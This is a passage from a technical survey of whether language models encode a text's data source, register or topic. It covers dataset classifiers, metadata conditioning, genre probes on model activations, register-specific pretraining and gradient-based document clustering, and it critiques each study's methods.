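Language models reproduce the differences between their training datasets in the text they generate. Mansour and Heckel tested three models, each trained on a single dataset: Falcon-7B on RefinedWeb, DCLM-7B on DCLM-Baseline, and a 1.8-billion-parameter model on FineWeb-Edu. They prompted each model with a single token and collected 8,192 texts. A classifier trained only on the original datasets identified the correct dataset for 89.2% of the generated texts, compared with 89.8% of original texts.

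The marks also remained after instruction tuning, which is further training on requests and answers. For Falcon-7B and DCLM-7B, accuracy was 97.4% on texts from the base models and 89.1% on texts from the tuned versions.

Models trained on several sources are more relevant to clustering than models trained on a single dataset, which never have to distinguish it from others. Mansour and Heckel estimated the training mixtures of two such multi-source models, each with 1.3 billion parameters. One was trained on four sources from SlimPajama (books, GitHub, Common Crawl and Wikipedia) and the other on all seven. They generated 2,048 texts from each model, classified them by source, and used the share assigned to each source as an estimate of its share in the training data.

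The estimates were close to the true shares for most sources, and the classifier assigned almost none of the first model's texts to arXiv or Stack Exchange, which were not in that model's training data. Its main error was labeling some Common Crawl texts as C4. This suggests that a model trained on a mixture still produces texts that each resemble one source. But code, books and encyclopedia articles also differ in topic and register, so this is weak evidence that models separate sources that differ only in processing.

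Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *LLMSurgeon*, correct such estimates for the classifier's usual mistakes. They first measure a matrix $C$, whose entry $C_{ij}$ is the average probability that the classifier gives to source $j$ for texts that really come from source $i$. If $\bar{p}$ is the classifier's average prediction on the generated texts, the estimated mixture is

$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\min_{\pi} \lVert C^\top \pi - \bar{p} \rVert^2$$

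where the entries of $\pi$ cannot be negative and must add up to 1. Suppose a classifier labels 90% of texts from source A as A, but also 20% of texts from source B. If it labels 83% of a model's output as A, then $0.9\pi + 0.2(1-\pi) = 0.83$, and A's corrected share is 90%.

The estimated mixture for LLaMA-1-7B, an early open model from Meta, overlapped with the published mixture by 95.1% across six broad sources. The correction contributed little, since the overlap was 93.4% without it. For Pythia-12B, which was trained on the Pile, the overlap was 66.0% across 17 sources.

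A high overlap is weaker evidence that the method works when one source dominates the training data. Web text made up 95.5% of the training data for the open model OLMo-2, so guessing "all web" would have given an overlap of 95.5%, higher than the method's 89.2%. For OLMo-1B, the same guess would have given 81.1%, and the method did clearly better at 94.5%. The estimates also depend on the prompts. The overlap for OLMo-1B fell to 22.7% when the prompts asked for explanatory prose.

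When Luo and colleagues counted C4 and Common Crawl as separate sources, the overlap for LLaMA-1-7B fell from 95.1% to 42.4%. They attribute the drop to C4 being a filtered subset of Common Crawl, which gives the two nearly the same distribution of text. That similarity can't fully explain the drop, because Mansour and Heckel's classifier also treated the two as separate and reached 98.25% accuracy on RedPajama-1T. Even if all its errors were on C4 and Common Crawl, it would still have placed about 95% of their texts correctly. Luo and colleagues trained on only 5,000 documents per source, from a cleaned version of RedPajama-1T, which may be too few to learn such fine distinctions. Generated text may also lose some of these distinctions.

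### Training with the source written before each text

A language model trained on several sources can predict text better if it identifies which source the text comes from. Mansour and Heckel measured how well small models predict text from DCLM-Baseline. Models trained on one of the other six datasets had perplexities between 45.4 and 57.2, while a model trained on DCLM-Baseline had 32.3. A model trained on an equal mixture of all seven reached 33.4, although only a seventh of its training data came from DCLM-Baseline. This model probably adjusts its predictions when it encounters signs of DCLM-Baseline, such as the blank lines.

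A formula in *Steerable by Design* (2026) describes this adaptation for an ideal predictor. If $c$ is the text so far, $w$ a possible next token and $s$ a possible source, the probability of $w$ is

$$P(w \mid c) = \sum_s P(s \mid c)\, P(w \mid s, c)$$

The factor $P(s \mid c)$ is the predictor's estimate of the source, and it changes as the predictor reads more text. A few sentences in the style of Reddit would shift its predictions towards the kind of text found on Reddit. In metadata conditioning, developers write the source, or another label, before each training text so the model doesn't have to infer it.

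*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained with and without metadata labels on artificial languages. Five choices between two sets of rules determined each text's grammar, giving 32 possible grammars. In models trained without labels, linear probes could identify the grammar from the hidden states even after a short prompt. In models trained with three or five labels, the same probes were close to chance after five tokens, but nearly as accurate as in the unlabelled models after 50 to 100.

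The difference also affected what the models wrote. Given the first five tokens of a text, the unlabelled model completed it grammatically 81% of the time, while the model trained with all five labels never did. With 25 tokens, the figures were 82% and 83%. Higuchi and colleagues' results are fairly direct evidence that a model can learn to infer a hidden source from text alone, and that training with labels weakens this ability when the text is short. But real sources determine much less about a text than these grammars do.

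In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) trained models on real web pages, putting the website's name before each document for the first 90% of training and leaving it out for the rest. Their 1.6-billion-parameter model averaged 56.7% on ten tasks, compared with 55.7% for ordinary training on the same 160 billion tokens. Ordinary training needed 240 billion tokens to match it. When they kept the names until the end of training and then tested the model without them, the score fell to 50.3%, so the model depended on them.

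Replacing each website's name with a random string gave the same 56.7%, so marking which documents belong together was enough to produce the gain. Using short topics written by a language model instead, such as "technology leader biography", gave 56.6%. Gao and colleagues conclude that grouping documents by source or by topic helps about equally, so the benefit is not evidence that source has a special role.

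Later experiments suggest that fine distinctions help more than coarse ones. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025) found that full web addresses improved training, while WebOrganizer's 24 topics and 24 formats did not. It failed to reproduce the gain from Gao and colleagues' schedule, possibly because it used different data and tests. *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) added finer labels. The scores below are averages over nine tasks for models with 1.5 billion parameters.

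| Text before each document | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7% |
| Full web address | 47.7% |
| Website name only | 47.2% |
| Rest of the address only | 46.9% |
| WebOrganizer topic and format | 46.7% |
| Free-form topic and format | 47.3% |
| Quality score, three levels | 46.6% |
| Quality score, finer scale | 47.3% |

The website name usually indicates format and quality, while the rest of the address often names the subject. The full address scored higher than either part alone, which suggests that the two parts contribute different information, although the gaps are small. Because the address combines these kinds of information, its success doesn't separate the effect of source from that of topic or register.

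Probes predicted a document's educational quality and a newspaper article's author better from the hidden states of models trained with web addresses. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues used authorship as a stand-in for writing style. They found no consistent pattern for topic. This fits the idea that source labels teach a model more about how texts are written than about their subjects, but the topic task was hard and may have hidden an effect.

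A web address can also affect what a model writes. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi asked a model trained with addresses to continue a sentence about what Paris is known for. With the address of a medical news site, it wrote about medical discoveries, and with Reddit's, it made chatty remarks about nightlife and cinema. The address changed both subject and style. Gao and colleagues found that putting Wikipedia's address before the text made output less toxic even in a model with no special training, though the effect was larger in a model trained with website names.

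Developers have begun to use these labels in training large models. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes an open model trained with each text's content type, language, domain and source placed before the text.

In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) tested whether such training makes a model better at using a source it is given. They trained pairs of models on the same news articles, with or without labels giving the web address, country and continent before each article. Then they asked questions whose answers depend on the country, such as which agency publishes the census, and told both models which country applied. They counted how often a model's preference switched to the right answer when the country changed. For models with 1 billion parameters, the rate was 6.0% without labels in training and 7.8% with them. For models with 3 billion, it was 21.4% and 24.1%. Increasing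 the model's size therefore raised the rate far more than adding labels did.

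## Reading genre and register from a model's activations

Linguists identify a register by features that tend to occur together. In 1988 Douglas Biber counted 67 such features in texts from 23 registers. *Neurobiber* (2025) gives pronouns, passive constructions, subordinate clauses and markers of the writer's stance as typical examples. Biber found six groups of features whose frequencies rise and fall together, and treated them as dimensions of register. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) names these dimensions. The first runs from "involved" to "informational" language, the second from narrative to non-narrative, and the fifth separates abstract from non-abstract information.

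To place a text on a dimension, researchers multiply its feature frequencies $x_f$ by weights $w_f$ that Biber published, and add up the results, as *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) describes:

$$D = \sum_f w_f x_f$$

Two invented 20-word texts on the same topic show how the counts can differ. The first is a forum post: "I got my flu shot yesterday and my arm's still sore. Why didn't they warn me? Did yours hurt too?" The second is from a clinical report: "After influenza vaccination, arm soreness was reported by most patients. Reactions were classified as mild and resolved within two days."

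| Feature | Forum post | Clinical report |
|---|---|---|
| First- and second-person pronouns | 5 | 0 |
| Contractions | 2 | 0 |
| Questions | 2 | 0 |
| Passive verbs | 0 | 2 |
| Nouns | 3 | 7 |

Pronouns and contractions move a text towards the involved end of the first dimension, and nouns move it towards the informational end. Passives mainly raise a text's score for abstract information on the fifth dimension. Real analyses need much longer texts, because adding or removing one question changes the counts in a short text a great deal.

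Biber's dimensions are continuous, but most work on language models uses discrete classes. These classes come mainly from the Corpus of Online Registers of English (CORE), which *Register identification from the unrestricted open Web* (Laippala, Rönnqvist and colleagues, 2022) released in full. CORE contains nearly 50,000 pages from an unrestricted sample of the English-language web. Its eight main registers are narrative, opinion, informational description, interactive discussion, how-to or instructions, informational persuasion (such as advertising), lyrical and spoken. Most divide further. For example, narrative includes news reports, sports reports and personal blogs.

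Four people labelled each page independently. Their votes often split in regular ways, for instance between narrative and opinion, and the researchers treat such pages as hybrids of two registers. A fine-tuned BERT model reached an F1 score of 68% on the corpus.

Classifiers may reach such scores partly by recognising topics. In *Exploring the role of lexis and grammar* (2021), Laippala, Egbert and colleagues review earlier systems that identified web registers from words or short sequences of characters. When other researchers changed the mix of topics in the test data, such systems became much less accurate. Grammatical features are less sensitive to topic, but 44 of them on their own gave a precision of only 34% and a recall of 40% on CORE. A probe on a language model's activations can use both kinds of information, so a high score doesn't show which one it uses.

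### Genre probes on Mistral-7B

In *Beyond Tokens in Language Models*, Benito-Rodriguez, Nasufi and colleagues (2025) used two datasets to test whether simple classifiers can identify a text's genre from the activations of Mistral-7B, an open decoder with 7 billion parameters.

The first dataset is synthetic. The researchers wrote 68 prompts meant to produce texts of particular genres and had Mistral generate similar ones, for a total of 669. Mistral's instruction-tuned version then wrote a text of at most 500 tokens for each prompt. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo divided the texts into chunks, mostly single paragraphs, and labelled each one. People reviewed the labels and removed mislabelled chunks. The final categories were instructional (1,159 chunks), explanatory (699), speech (548), narrative (542) and code (290).

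The second dataset has about 23,000 pages from CORE, each with one label for the whole text. The researchers merged CORE's fine-grained categories into eight classes, which differ from its eight main registers. News reports, sports reports and personal blogs became separate classes, and no class covers lyrical or spoken texts. The largest class has 6,992 news reports, and the smallest has 214 instructional pages.

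The researchers ran each text through Mistral. At every layer, they averaged the hidden states, the attention outputs and the feed-forward outputs over the tokens. They then trained a range of standard scikit-learn classifiers on 80% of the data and tested them on the rest. They scored the classifiers by macro F1, which averages the F1 scores of all classes so that a rare class counts as much as a common one.

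The best probes reached 0.98 on the synthetic chunks and 0.71 on CORE, and scores generally rose in deeper layers. As a control, the researchers repeated the procedure on a copy of Mistral with random weights. Probes on the trained model scored higher on both datasets.

Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues overstate their result when they argue that beating the control means the probes rely on true representations rather than spurious correlations. A network with random weights still turns different words into different vectors, so the control estimates how much a classifier can learn from the input when the model is untrained. Training improves a model's representation of topics as well as genres, so a probe that depended entirely on topic could also beat the control.

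### What could explain the higher score

Data source in the usual sense can't explain the score of 0.98, because Mistral wrote all the synthetic texts. But using these texts also makes the task easier. Each prompt asked for a recognisable genre, and the resulting texts are probably much more uniform than what people publish on the web.

A more serious problem is that a probe can identify the genre from the topic if most stories are about inventors and most code is about geometry. For example, one prompt asks for a C++ class that computes the area of a shape, and another asks for a tale about a machine that predicts the future. Code is also easy to recognise from its symbols alone.

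Some of the texts contain more than one genre. In the tale about the machine, GPT-4 labelled most paragraphs as narrative, but it labelled the one describing how the machine works as explanatory. Topic is almost constant within such a text, so a probe relying on it would tend to confuse the two genres. With a score of 0.98, the probes can have made few such errors, which suggests that they also used something other than broad subject matter. The paper doesn't report separate scores for these mixed texts.

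The train-test split may also have raised the score. The dataset has about five labelled chunks per prompt, and the paper doesn't mention keeping chunks from the same text together. With a random split, a test chunk from a five-chunk text would have at least one of the other four in the training data more than 99% of the time. Neighbouring paragraphs share characters, vocabulary and often a genre, so a probe could identify the text and repeat its label.

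Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues attribute the lower score on CORE to its larger number of classes and their similarity. The disagreements among CORE's human labellers support the second reason. The score of 0.71 is better evidence about ordinary web pages, but it doesn't separate register from topic either. Sports reports differ from other news reports mainly in their subject, and discussion forums may share page layouts unrelated to the situation in which people write.

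The researchers also plotted the texts in two dimensions, using vectors from a separate embedding model, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B. The synthetic categories partly matched visible groups, while the CORE classes overlapped until they were almost indistinguishable. Probes could still separate the CORE classes to some extent. Probes can often separate classes that don't form distinct clusters, but here the plots and the probes used different models.

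### Tests that vary the topic

A direct way to check whether a genre classifier relies on topic is to train it on some subjects and test it on others. Roussinov, Sharoff and Puchnina (2024), in *Controlling Out-of-Domain Gaps in LLMs for Genre Classification and Generated Text Detection*, did this with prompts instead of probes. They gave models five labelled examples from a pair of genres and asked them to classify new texts, all on one topic such as entertainment. The examples were either on the same topic as the new texts or on other topics. Guessing would score 50%.

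| Model | Same topic | Other topics | Other topics, told to ignore topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.4% | 68.8% | 76.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 85.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.4% | 75.6% | 82.0% |

The instructions in the last column also listed features to consider, such as tone, sentence structure and purpose. They recovered a third of GPT-4o's loss and nearly three-quarters of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, so these models could recognise the genres fairly well when given a list of features. With examples alone, they relied partly on topic. A probe also learns only from labelled examples, and Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues did not test theirs on new subjects.

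Even this design does not control for source. The texts come from a corpus, described in *BERT Goes Off-Topic* (2023), in which each genre has its own source. The news, for instance, comes from a newswire archive and the personal writing from a collection of blogs. Roussinov and colleagues cut 1,000-character passages from random positions to reduce clues from document structure, but a newswire's house style would remain.

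Tests across languages remove some of those clues. *Beyond the English Web* (2021) trained multilingual models on the English CORE registers and tested them on French, Swedish and Finnish pages. The models did about as well as, or better than, earlier classifiers had done on English, though hybrid pages remained difficult. English phrases and the templates of particular English websites can't explain this transfer, so it counts against source as the main explanation. Topic could still explain it, because a multilingual model can recognise a recipe or a football match in any language it knows.

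### Embeddings trained to ignore content

Researchers can also train a model to disregard topic, instead of checking an existing model for it. In *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*, Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022) fine-tuned RoBERTa on Reddit comments. For each comment, the model had to choose which of two others was by the same author. If the wrong option comes from a random part of Reddit, the model can often succeed by picking the comment on the same subject. In the strictest version, the researchers took the wrong option from the same conversation as the first comment, so topic was of little help.

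They then tested whether the resulting vectors reflected style or content more strongly. Each test compared a sentence with two others, one in the same style with different content and one with the same content in a different style. The table shows how often the sentence in the same style was closer to the original.

| Training | Same style closer |
|---|---|
| RoBERTa without fine-tuning | 5% |
| Alternative from anywhere | 24% |
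| Alternative from the same forum | 32% |
| Alternative from the same conversation | 42% |

Before fine-tuning, content almost always outweighed style. Fine-tuning considerably reduced the influence of content, but content still outweighed style in most cases. The test is hard because sentences with the same content usually share many words. Results also varied by type of style. The strictest model matched sentences by style rather than content 69% of the time for formal and informal language, but only 4% of the time for contractions.

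Wegmann and colleagues sorted 14,756 comments into seven clusters using the strictest model's vectors. Of the pairs of comments by the same author, 46.2% shared a cluster, compared with 20.1% for random groups of the same sizes. In one cluster, 97% of comments had no final punctuation mark. Another contained most of the comments with a lower-case "i" for "I", a third had curly apostrophes instead of straight ones, and a fourth had many line breaks. With the original RoBERTa, one cluster held 86.7% of the comments, and the other sizeable clusters differed mostly in comment length and whether the comments contained links.

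With topic suppressed, the most visible differences between clusters were in typing. Wegmann and colleagues note that such differences are also the easiest for a reader to spot, so the clusters may reflect subtler ones too. Typing habits are not the same as register, though, since all the comments come from online discussion and an apostrophe's shape may depend more on the writer's phone than on their purpose. Vectors that exclude content can therefore still group texts by personal habit or software.

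*StyleDistance* (2024) controls for content more tightly than methods that use conversations as a stand-in for topic, since two people in one conversation may still write about different things. A language model writes pairs of texts that match in content but differ in one of 40 style features, and an embedding model trains on those pairs. However, the researchers choose in advance which differences the vectors should represent, so clusters of these vectors would be weak evidence of how an ordinary language model groups texts.

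### Clustering without genre labels

There is little evidence that language models group texts by register without supervision. The subtitles cluster in BERT, which also included questions and pronouns from other corpora, is suggestive, but the web-page clusters matched format only weakly. Argamon describes a 2011 study in which Gries, Newman and Shaoul clustered two corpora by their three-word sequences and recovered fine-grained registers well. However, word sequences also reflect topic, and the study did not use a language model. None of the studies below clusters a large decoder's hidden states and compares the result with CORE's registers while keeping topic fixed.

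*Embedding Style Beyond Topics* (Icard, Zve and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a controlled test, with a small literary experiment. The experiment started with 73 of Raymond Queneau's retellings of one incident on a bus, each in a different style, and 73 very short news items by Félix Fénéon, on many subjects in one style. GPT-4o then rewrote Queneau's stories in Fénéon's style and Fénéon's items in Queneau's styles. This gave four classes of equal size, in both French and English.

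The researchers sorted embeddings from 12 models into four clusters and averaged the clusters' purity and NMI with the four classes. Clusters that followed topic alone could not separate an original from its rewrite, so their purity could be at most 0.5 and their NMI at most 0.67, for an average of at most about 0.58. After PCA to two dimensions, mistral-embed scored 0.85 in French and 0.75 in English, so something besides topic affected its clusters. This was probably style, though length may have helped in English, where the prompt limited the rewrites of Queneau to fewer than 30 words. Other models scored much lower, including MiniLM, which scored 0.39 in French.

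Topic still had a larger effect than style overall. Icard and colleagues found that the vectors for texts with varied topics and one style spread further from their centre than the vectors for texts with one topic and varied styles. This held for 9 of the 12 models in French and 11 in English. Queneau's styles are deliberately extreme, so ordinary differences in style would probably matter even less.

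On a much larger scale, Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and Plank (2021), in *How Universal is Genre in Universal Dependencies?*, clustered sentences from 200 grammatically annotated collections in 114 languages. The collections carry 18 genre labels, such as news, fiction, spoken and social media. They averaged multilingual BERT's hidden states over each sentence and fitted 18 clusters with a Gaussian mixture model. Sentences from the same single-genre collection usually stayed together (90% purity), but different collections of the same genre fell in the same cluster only 45% of the time, and the clusters followed language more than genre. A few clusters did have a clear genre. For example, markers such as "@user" grouped tweets together.

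Clustering each collection separately worked better. The researchers made as many clusters as the collection had genres, then matched clusters across collections. On sentences with known genres, this gave an F1 of 54 with BERT and 51 with counts of short character sequences, compared with 47 for labeling every sentence in a collection with the most widespread of its genres. The gain is modest, and the method requires knowing which genres each collection contains. Some of the labels, such as medical, legal and wiki, also describe topic or source, so even a perfect match would not show that the clusters follow register.

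What a model learns to predict may influence its clusters. *From Topic to Transition Structure* (2026) compares two groupings of passages from thousands of books. Clusters of ordinary BGE embeddings followed content, so passages about fear were grouped together whether they came from a chase or a quiet scene at home. A second model learned which passages tend to occur near one another, and its clusters followed the passages' role in a story. One cluster, named "direct confrontation and negotiation", had passages from 52% of the books, ranging from diplomatic talks to drawing-room arguments. This fits the idea that training on matching content favours topic clusters. But descriptions of clusters are weaker evidence than agreement with existing register labels, and a passage's role in a story is only partly a matter of register.

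### Training on one register at a time

The register of the training text can affect a model's abilities whether or not the model forms register clusters. Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Register Always Matters*, tested this effect by training models on web text from single registers. Their data came from HPLT v2, a large web corpus that an automatic classifier had already labelled by register. The labels follow a scheme derived from CORE, with machine translation as a ninth main class. The classifier is a version of XLM-R fine-tuned on manually labelled pages (*An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)*, 2025).

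Each model had 1.71 billion parameters and trained on about 100 billion tokens. The researchers trained one for each main register, two for narrower registers (news and description) and one for pages the classifier had labelled as both instructions and informational description. They also trained five on combinations, with equal shares of each part. Each score is a model's average accuracy on nine multiple-choice benchmarks.

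| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Hybrid pages, instructions, description and opinion | 47.5% |
| The same four plus narrative | 47.2% |
| Hybrid pages, instructions and description | 46.6% |
| FineWeb, for comparison | 46.6% |
| Hybrid pages only | 46.5% |
| Random sample of HPLT | 45.7% |
| Description | 45.2% |
| Opinion | 44.7% |
| Instructions | 44.7% |
| Narrative | 44.1% |
| Informational description | 43.7% |
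| Interactive discussion | 43.1% |
| Spoken | 42.2% |
| News | 41.8% |
| Informational persuasion | 39.3% |
| Machine translation | 37.4% |
| Lyrical | 35.8% |

No single main register matched the random sample, so variety helped. The hybrid pages did better than the sample, and adding opinion to the three informational and instructional parts raised the score by 0.9 points. Adding discussion to the five-part combination lowered its score to 46.4%. Myntti and colleagues trained only one model per dataset, so differences of less than a point are uncertain, but the range from 36% to 47% is too wide to be noise. Lyrics scored low partly because none of the benchmarks tests poetry. The lyrical model was also trained on the same 20 billion tokens about five times.

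These results are about labels that a supervised classifier gave to training data. The researchers did not examine the models' activations or cluster anything. A model could benefit from training on a good mixture of registers without grouping texts by register internally.

Myntti and colleagues also did not hold topic constant, and scores on individual benchmarks suggest that it contributed to the differences between models. The model trained on instructions was among the best on PIQA, which tests knowledge of how to handle physical objects, but among the worst on the exam-style questions of MMLU. The model trained on informational description did best on MMLU and on science questions. The model trained on news was weak overall but did comparatively well on MMLU, which they attribute to news coverage of politics, business and science. In each case, the topics of the pages could explain the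 result as well as their register could. Separating the two would require training models on different registers with the same mix of topics. This is possible with corpora labelled for both, such as WebOrganizer's.

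## Documents grouped by the gradients they produce

Grouping documents by their gradients brings together texts that would change a model in similar ways, even if the texts don't resemble each other. *DIDS* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of mathematical proofs and computer programs. Both may teach a model the same kind of logical reasoning, though people usually put them in different groups.

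A short calculation shows why this matters for training. Write $g_i$ for the gradient of text $i$. One training step on that text, with learning rate $\eta$, changes the model's weights by $-\eta g_i$, and changes its loss on another text $j$ by approximately

$$\Delta L_j \approx -\eta \, g_i \cdot g_j$$

If the dot product of two texts' gradients is positive, training on one also improves the model's predictions on the other, at least for a small step from the current weights. Training on a text therefore improves predictions on texts with similar gradients.

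A gradient also depends on the model's mistakes. In the output layer, a token with hidden state $h$ contributes the matrix $h r^\top$, where $r$ is the prediction error, the difference between the predicted probabilities and the token that actually came next. For two tokens, the dot product of these contributions is

$$(h \cdot h')\,(r \cdot r')$$

It can be large only if both the hidden states and the errors overlap. A token that the model predicts almost perfectly contributes almost nothing, whatever its topic.

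### Compressing and clustering gradients

For a model with half a billion weights, the gradients of 100,000 documents would take up about 200 terabytes. Researchers usually compress them by random projection, which multiplies each gradient by a matrix $R$ of random numbers:

$$\tilde{g}_i = R^\top g_i$$

The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma explains why this works. For $m$ points and a tolerance $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1, more than $8\ln(m)/\varepsilon^2$ dimensions are enough to keep every squared pairwise distance within a factor of $1 \pm \varepsilon$. The number of dimensions needed depends on the number of documents, not on the size of the model. With 100,000 documents and 5,000 dimensions, no squared distance needs to change by more than about 14%, and most change by far less. K-means then groups the compressed gradients like any other vectors.

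Small errors from projection can still matter. Two gradients of length 1 have a squared distance of 2 if they are at right angles, and 1.9 if their cosine similarity is 0.05. The difference between an unrelated pair and a weakly related one can therefore be smaller than the error that projection is guaranteed to stay within. *GradientSpace* (Sridharan, Ravikumar and colleagues, 2025) argues that projection loses useful information. It clusters uncompressed gradients instead, but only for LoRA weights, a small set of extra weights that developers can train in place of the whole model. This method scored 4.2 points higher on average than an earlier one that used projection. The two methods also handle new questions differently, so the gain may not come from avoiding projection.

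### Source, semantic and gradient clusters compared

In *Data Strategies for Large Language Models*, Xu and colleagues grouped the same 115,839 SlimPajama documents in three ways. They took at most 20,000 documents from each of the corpus's seven sources, which kept the two large web collections from dominating the sample. The first grouping used the source labels. The second clustered embeddings from stella_en_400M_v5, a model built for search and for measuring similarity of meaning. The third clustered projected gradients from Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small instruction-tuned decoder, after scaling each gradient to length 1.

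They reduced both sets of vectors to 50 principal components and ran k-means with seven clusters from ten different starting positions. By both NMI and ARI, the semantic clusters matched the sources more closely than the gradient clusters did, and the two sets of clusters matched each other least. The order was the same with 25 and 100 clusters, so it doesn't depend on having as many clusters as sources.

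This order is expected if the two kinds of cluster have little in common except their relation to source. Suppose there are two equally common sources, and semantic clustering assigns 90% of documents to the right one while gradient clustering assigns 80%. If their errors are unrelated, the two agree on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74% of documents, which is less than either agrees with source. The result suggests that embeddings and gradients divide the documents within a source differently, although other patterns of overlap could produce the same order.

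SlimPajama's sources also differ in topic and register, so the result doesn't show that embeddings detect where a text came from. Xu and colleagues did not compare the clusters with topic or register labels.

The two sets of vectors also came from different models, one of them trained to represent meaning. Clustering Qwen's own hidden states would show whether the difference comes from using gradients or from using another model. Noise could also explain the difference, since partly arbitrary gradient clusters would match everything less well. Repeating the clustering with gradients from a second model would help rule this out.

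### What the gradient clusters contain

Sridharan and colleagues also compared gradients with embeddings, using 500 sentence pairs from a semantic similarity benchmark. The similarity of two sentences' embeddings poorly predicted the similarity of their gradients in Llama-2-7B. The relation might be closer for longer texts, because a single sentence has so few tokens that one or two surprising words can determine much of its gradient.

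They then clustered a mixture of four datasets, with 3,000 examples each of finance questions, children's stories, programming tasks and mathematics problems. Four of the seven clusters have typical words that point to a single dataset, such as "stock" and "tax", or "girl" and "mom". The other three are less clear. One combines "function" and "return" with "price" and "calculate", another combines "prime" and "matrix" with "loop", and a third has "explain", "because" and "however".

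Sridharan and colleagues conclude that the clusters follow functional roles rather than dataset labels. The third cluster fits this conclusion best, because its words suggest explanation on any subject, which is close to a register. The other two are more doubtful. A programming exercise about prices would contain all the words in the first list, so the first cluster might include no finance questions. The four datasets also differ in topic, source and register at once.

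Another result suggests that these clusters are similar to semantic ones. To answer a new question, the system must choose a cluster from the text alone. A small classifier on top of a frozen text encoder did this with 99.4% accuracy. Choosing the cluster with the nearest average embedding scored 95.1%, and matching keywords scored 78.5%. If accuracy here means agreement with the gradient clusters, the embeddings contained nearly all the information needed to reproduce them. In this mixture, then, the gradient clusters seem to follow mostly familiar divisions, despite the weak relation between individual sentences.

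*Data Strategies* reports much less agreement on SlimPajama, but it compared two clusterings, which is a harder test than training a classifier to predict the clusters.

Within a single field, gradient clusters can match types of task. *Clustering-Based Balanced Sampling and Allocation with Data Parallelism for High-Performance Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes four clusters of programming instructions, one of them mainly problems about algorithms and data structures. Of 400 sampled instructions, 328 matched the main category of their cluster, a purity of 82%. The researchers chose each category after inspecting the cluster, so the purity is probably higher than it would be with labels fixed beforehand.

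### DoGraph and the distance between mean gradients

Xu and colleagues propose the training method DoGraph in *Rethinking Data Mixing from the Perspective of Large Language Models*, which has the same lead author as *Data Strategies*. They define a domain as a probability distribution over token sequences, so two collections are different domains if their distributions differ in any way, including in topic, source or register.

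Their theorem concerns the average gradient of each domain. If $\bar{g}(P)$ is the average gradient of texts drawn from distribution $P$, then

$$\lVert \bar{g}(P_1) - \bar{g}(P_2) \rVert^2 = \mathrm{MMD}_k^2(P_1, P_2), \qquad k(s,s') = g(s)\cdot g(s')$$

MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy, a standard measure of the distance between two distributions. It relies on a kernel $k$, a function that measures the similarity of two texts, which in this case is the dot product of their gradients. Written out, the squared MMD is

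$$\mathbb{E}[k(s_1,s_1')] + \mathbb{E}[k(s_2,s_2')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(s_1,s_2)]$$

where $s_1$ and $s_1'$ are independent texts from the first domain, and $s_2$ and $s_2'$ from the second. The distance is large when texts have gradients similar to others in their own domain but not to those in the other.

Xu and colleagues state the theorem for a simplified transformer. They replace the softmax function, which turns attention scores into weights, with a linear approximation, so that each token attends almost equally to all tokens. They also make the layers after attention linear. These assumptions let them show that each gradient is a linear function of the prediction error. The equation for the distance holds without these assumptions, because expanding the square on the left gives the three terms above for any model whose gradients have finite averages and variances.

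The theorem is therefore quite general, but it doesn't establish that gradients reveal every difference between domains. If two domains have different average gradients, their distributions must differ, but very different distributions can also have the same average gradient. The distance between average gradients also depends on the model's current weights, so it can shrink during training while the texts stay the same.

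### Source separation during training

Xu and colleagues plotted the gradients of GPT2-Mini, a very small model, at several points while it trained on a fifth of SlimPajama. At the start, texts from sources such as C4, Wikipedia, books and arXiv formed separate groups, which merged into one as training went on. They interpret this as the model learning language structure that the sources share, and argue that domains should be based on how the model processes the texts, which changes during training, instead of on human labels.

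The groups at the start of training probably reflect vocabulary and formatting, much as groups based on word counts would, because the model hasn't learned anything yet. An untrained model gives every token about the same probability, so its errors on a text depend mainly on which tokens the text contains. Brackets and indentation in code, or mathematical symbols in arXiv papers, would be enough to separate the sources.

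The later overlap has at least two possible explanations besides a loss of source information. The plots show only the two principal components in which the gradients vary most, and the sources may still differ in the many others. Those two components can also change from one checkpoint to the next. A better test would be to train a probe on the full gradients at each checkpoint, or to track the normalized mutual information between clusters and sources over time.

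Second, the sources' average gradients can move closer together because the model has learned to tell the sources apart. Suppose that after a certain phrase the next token is "yes" 80% of the time in source A and 20% of the time in source B. The table gives the average error for "yes", which is the predicted probability minus the actual frequency.

| Model | Error in source A | Error in source B |
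|---|---|---|
| Predicts 50% in both sources | −0.3 | +0.3 |
| Recognises the source and predicts 80% or 20% | 0 | 0 |

A model that ignores the source makes opposite errors on the two sources, so their average gradients point in opposite directions. Once the model recognises the source from the earlier text and adjusts its predictions, the average error on each source is zero. The average gradients then no longer distinguish the sources, although individual errors still carry some information about the source and the model's hidden states must represent it. A real model never fits its data this well, but the example shows that the average gradients can become the same while the model still represents the sources differently.

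The comparison in *Data Strategies* also suggests that source differences remain in gradients after training. It used a finished model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, and the gradient clusters still matched the sources better than they matched the semantic clusters. Because GPT2-Mini is a different model, this doesn't show how the match changed as either one trained.

Topic still matters late in training, according to *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026), which measures how well individual training examples align with a model's progress towards its final weights. In the first half of training, texts on computers and science made up a large share of the least aligned examples. Later, their share fell and the share of books and literature rose. This suggests that the useful topics change during training, rather than that the differences between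 topics gradually disappear.

### Training with gradient clusters

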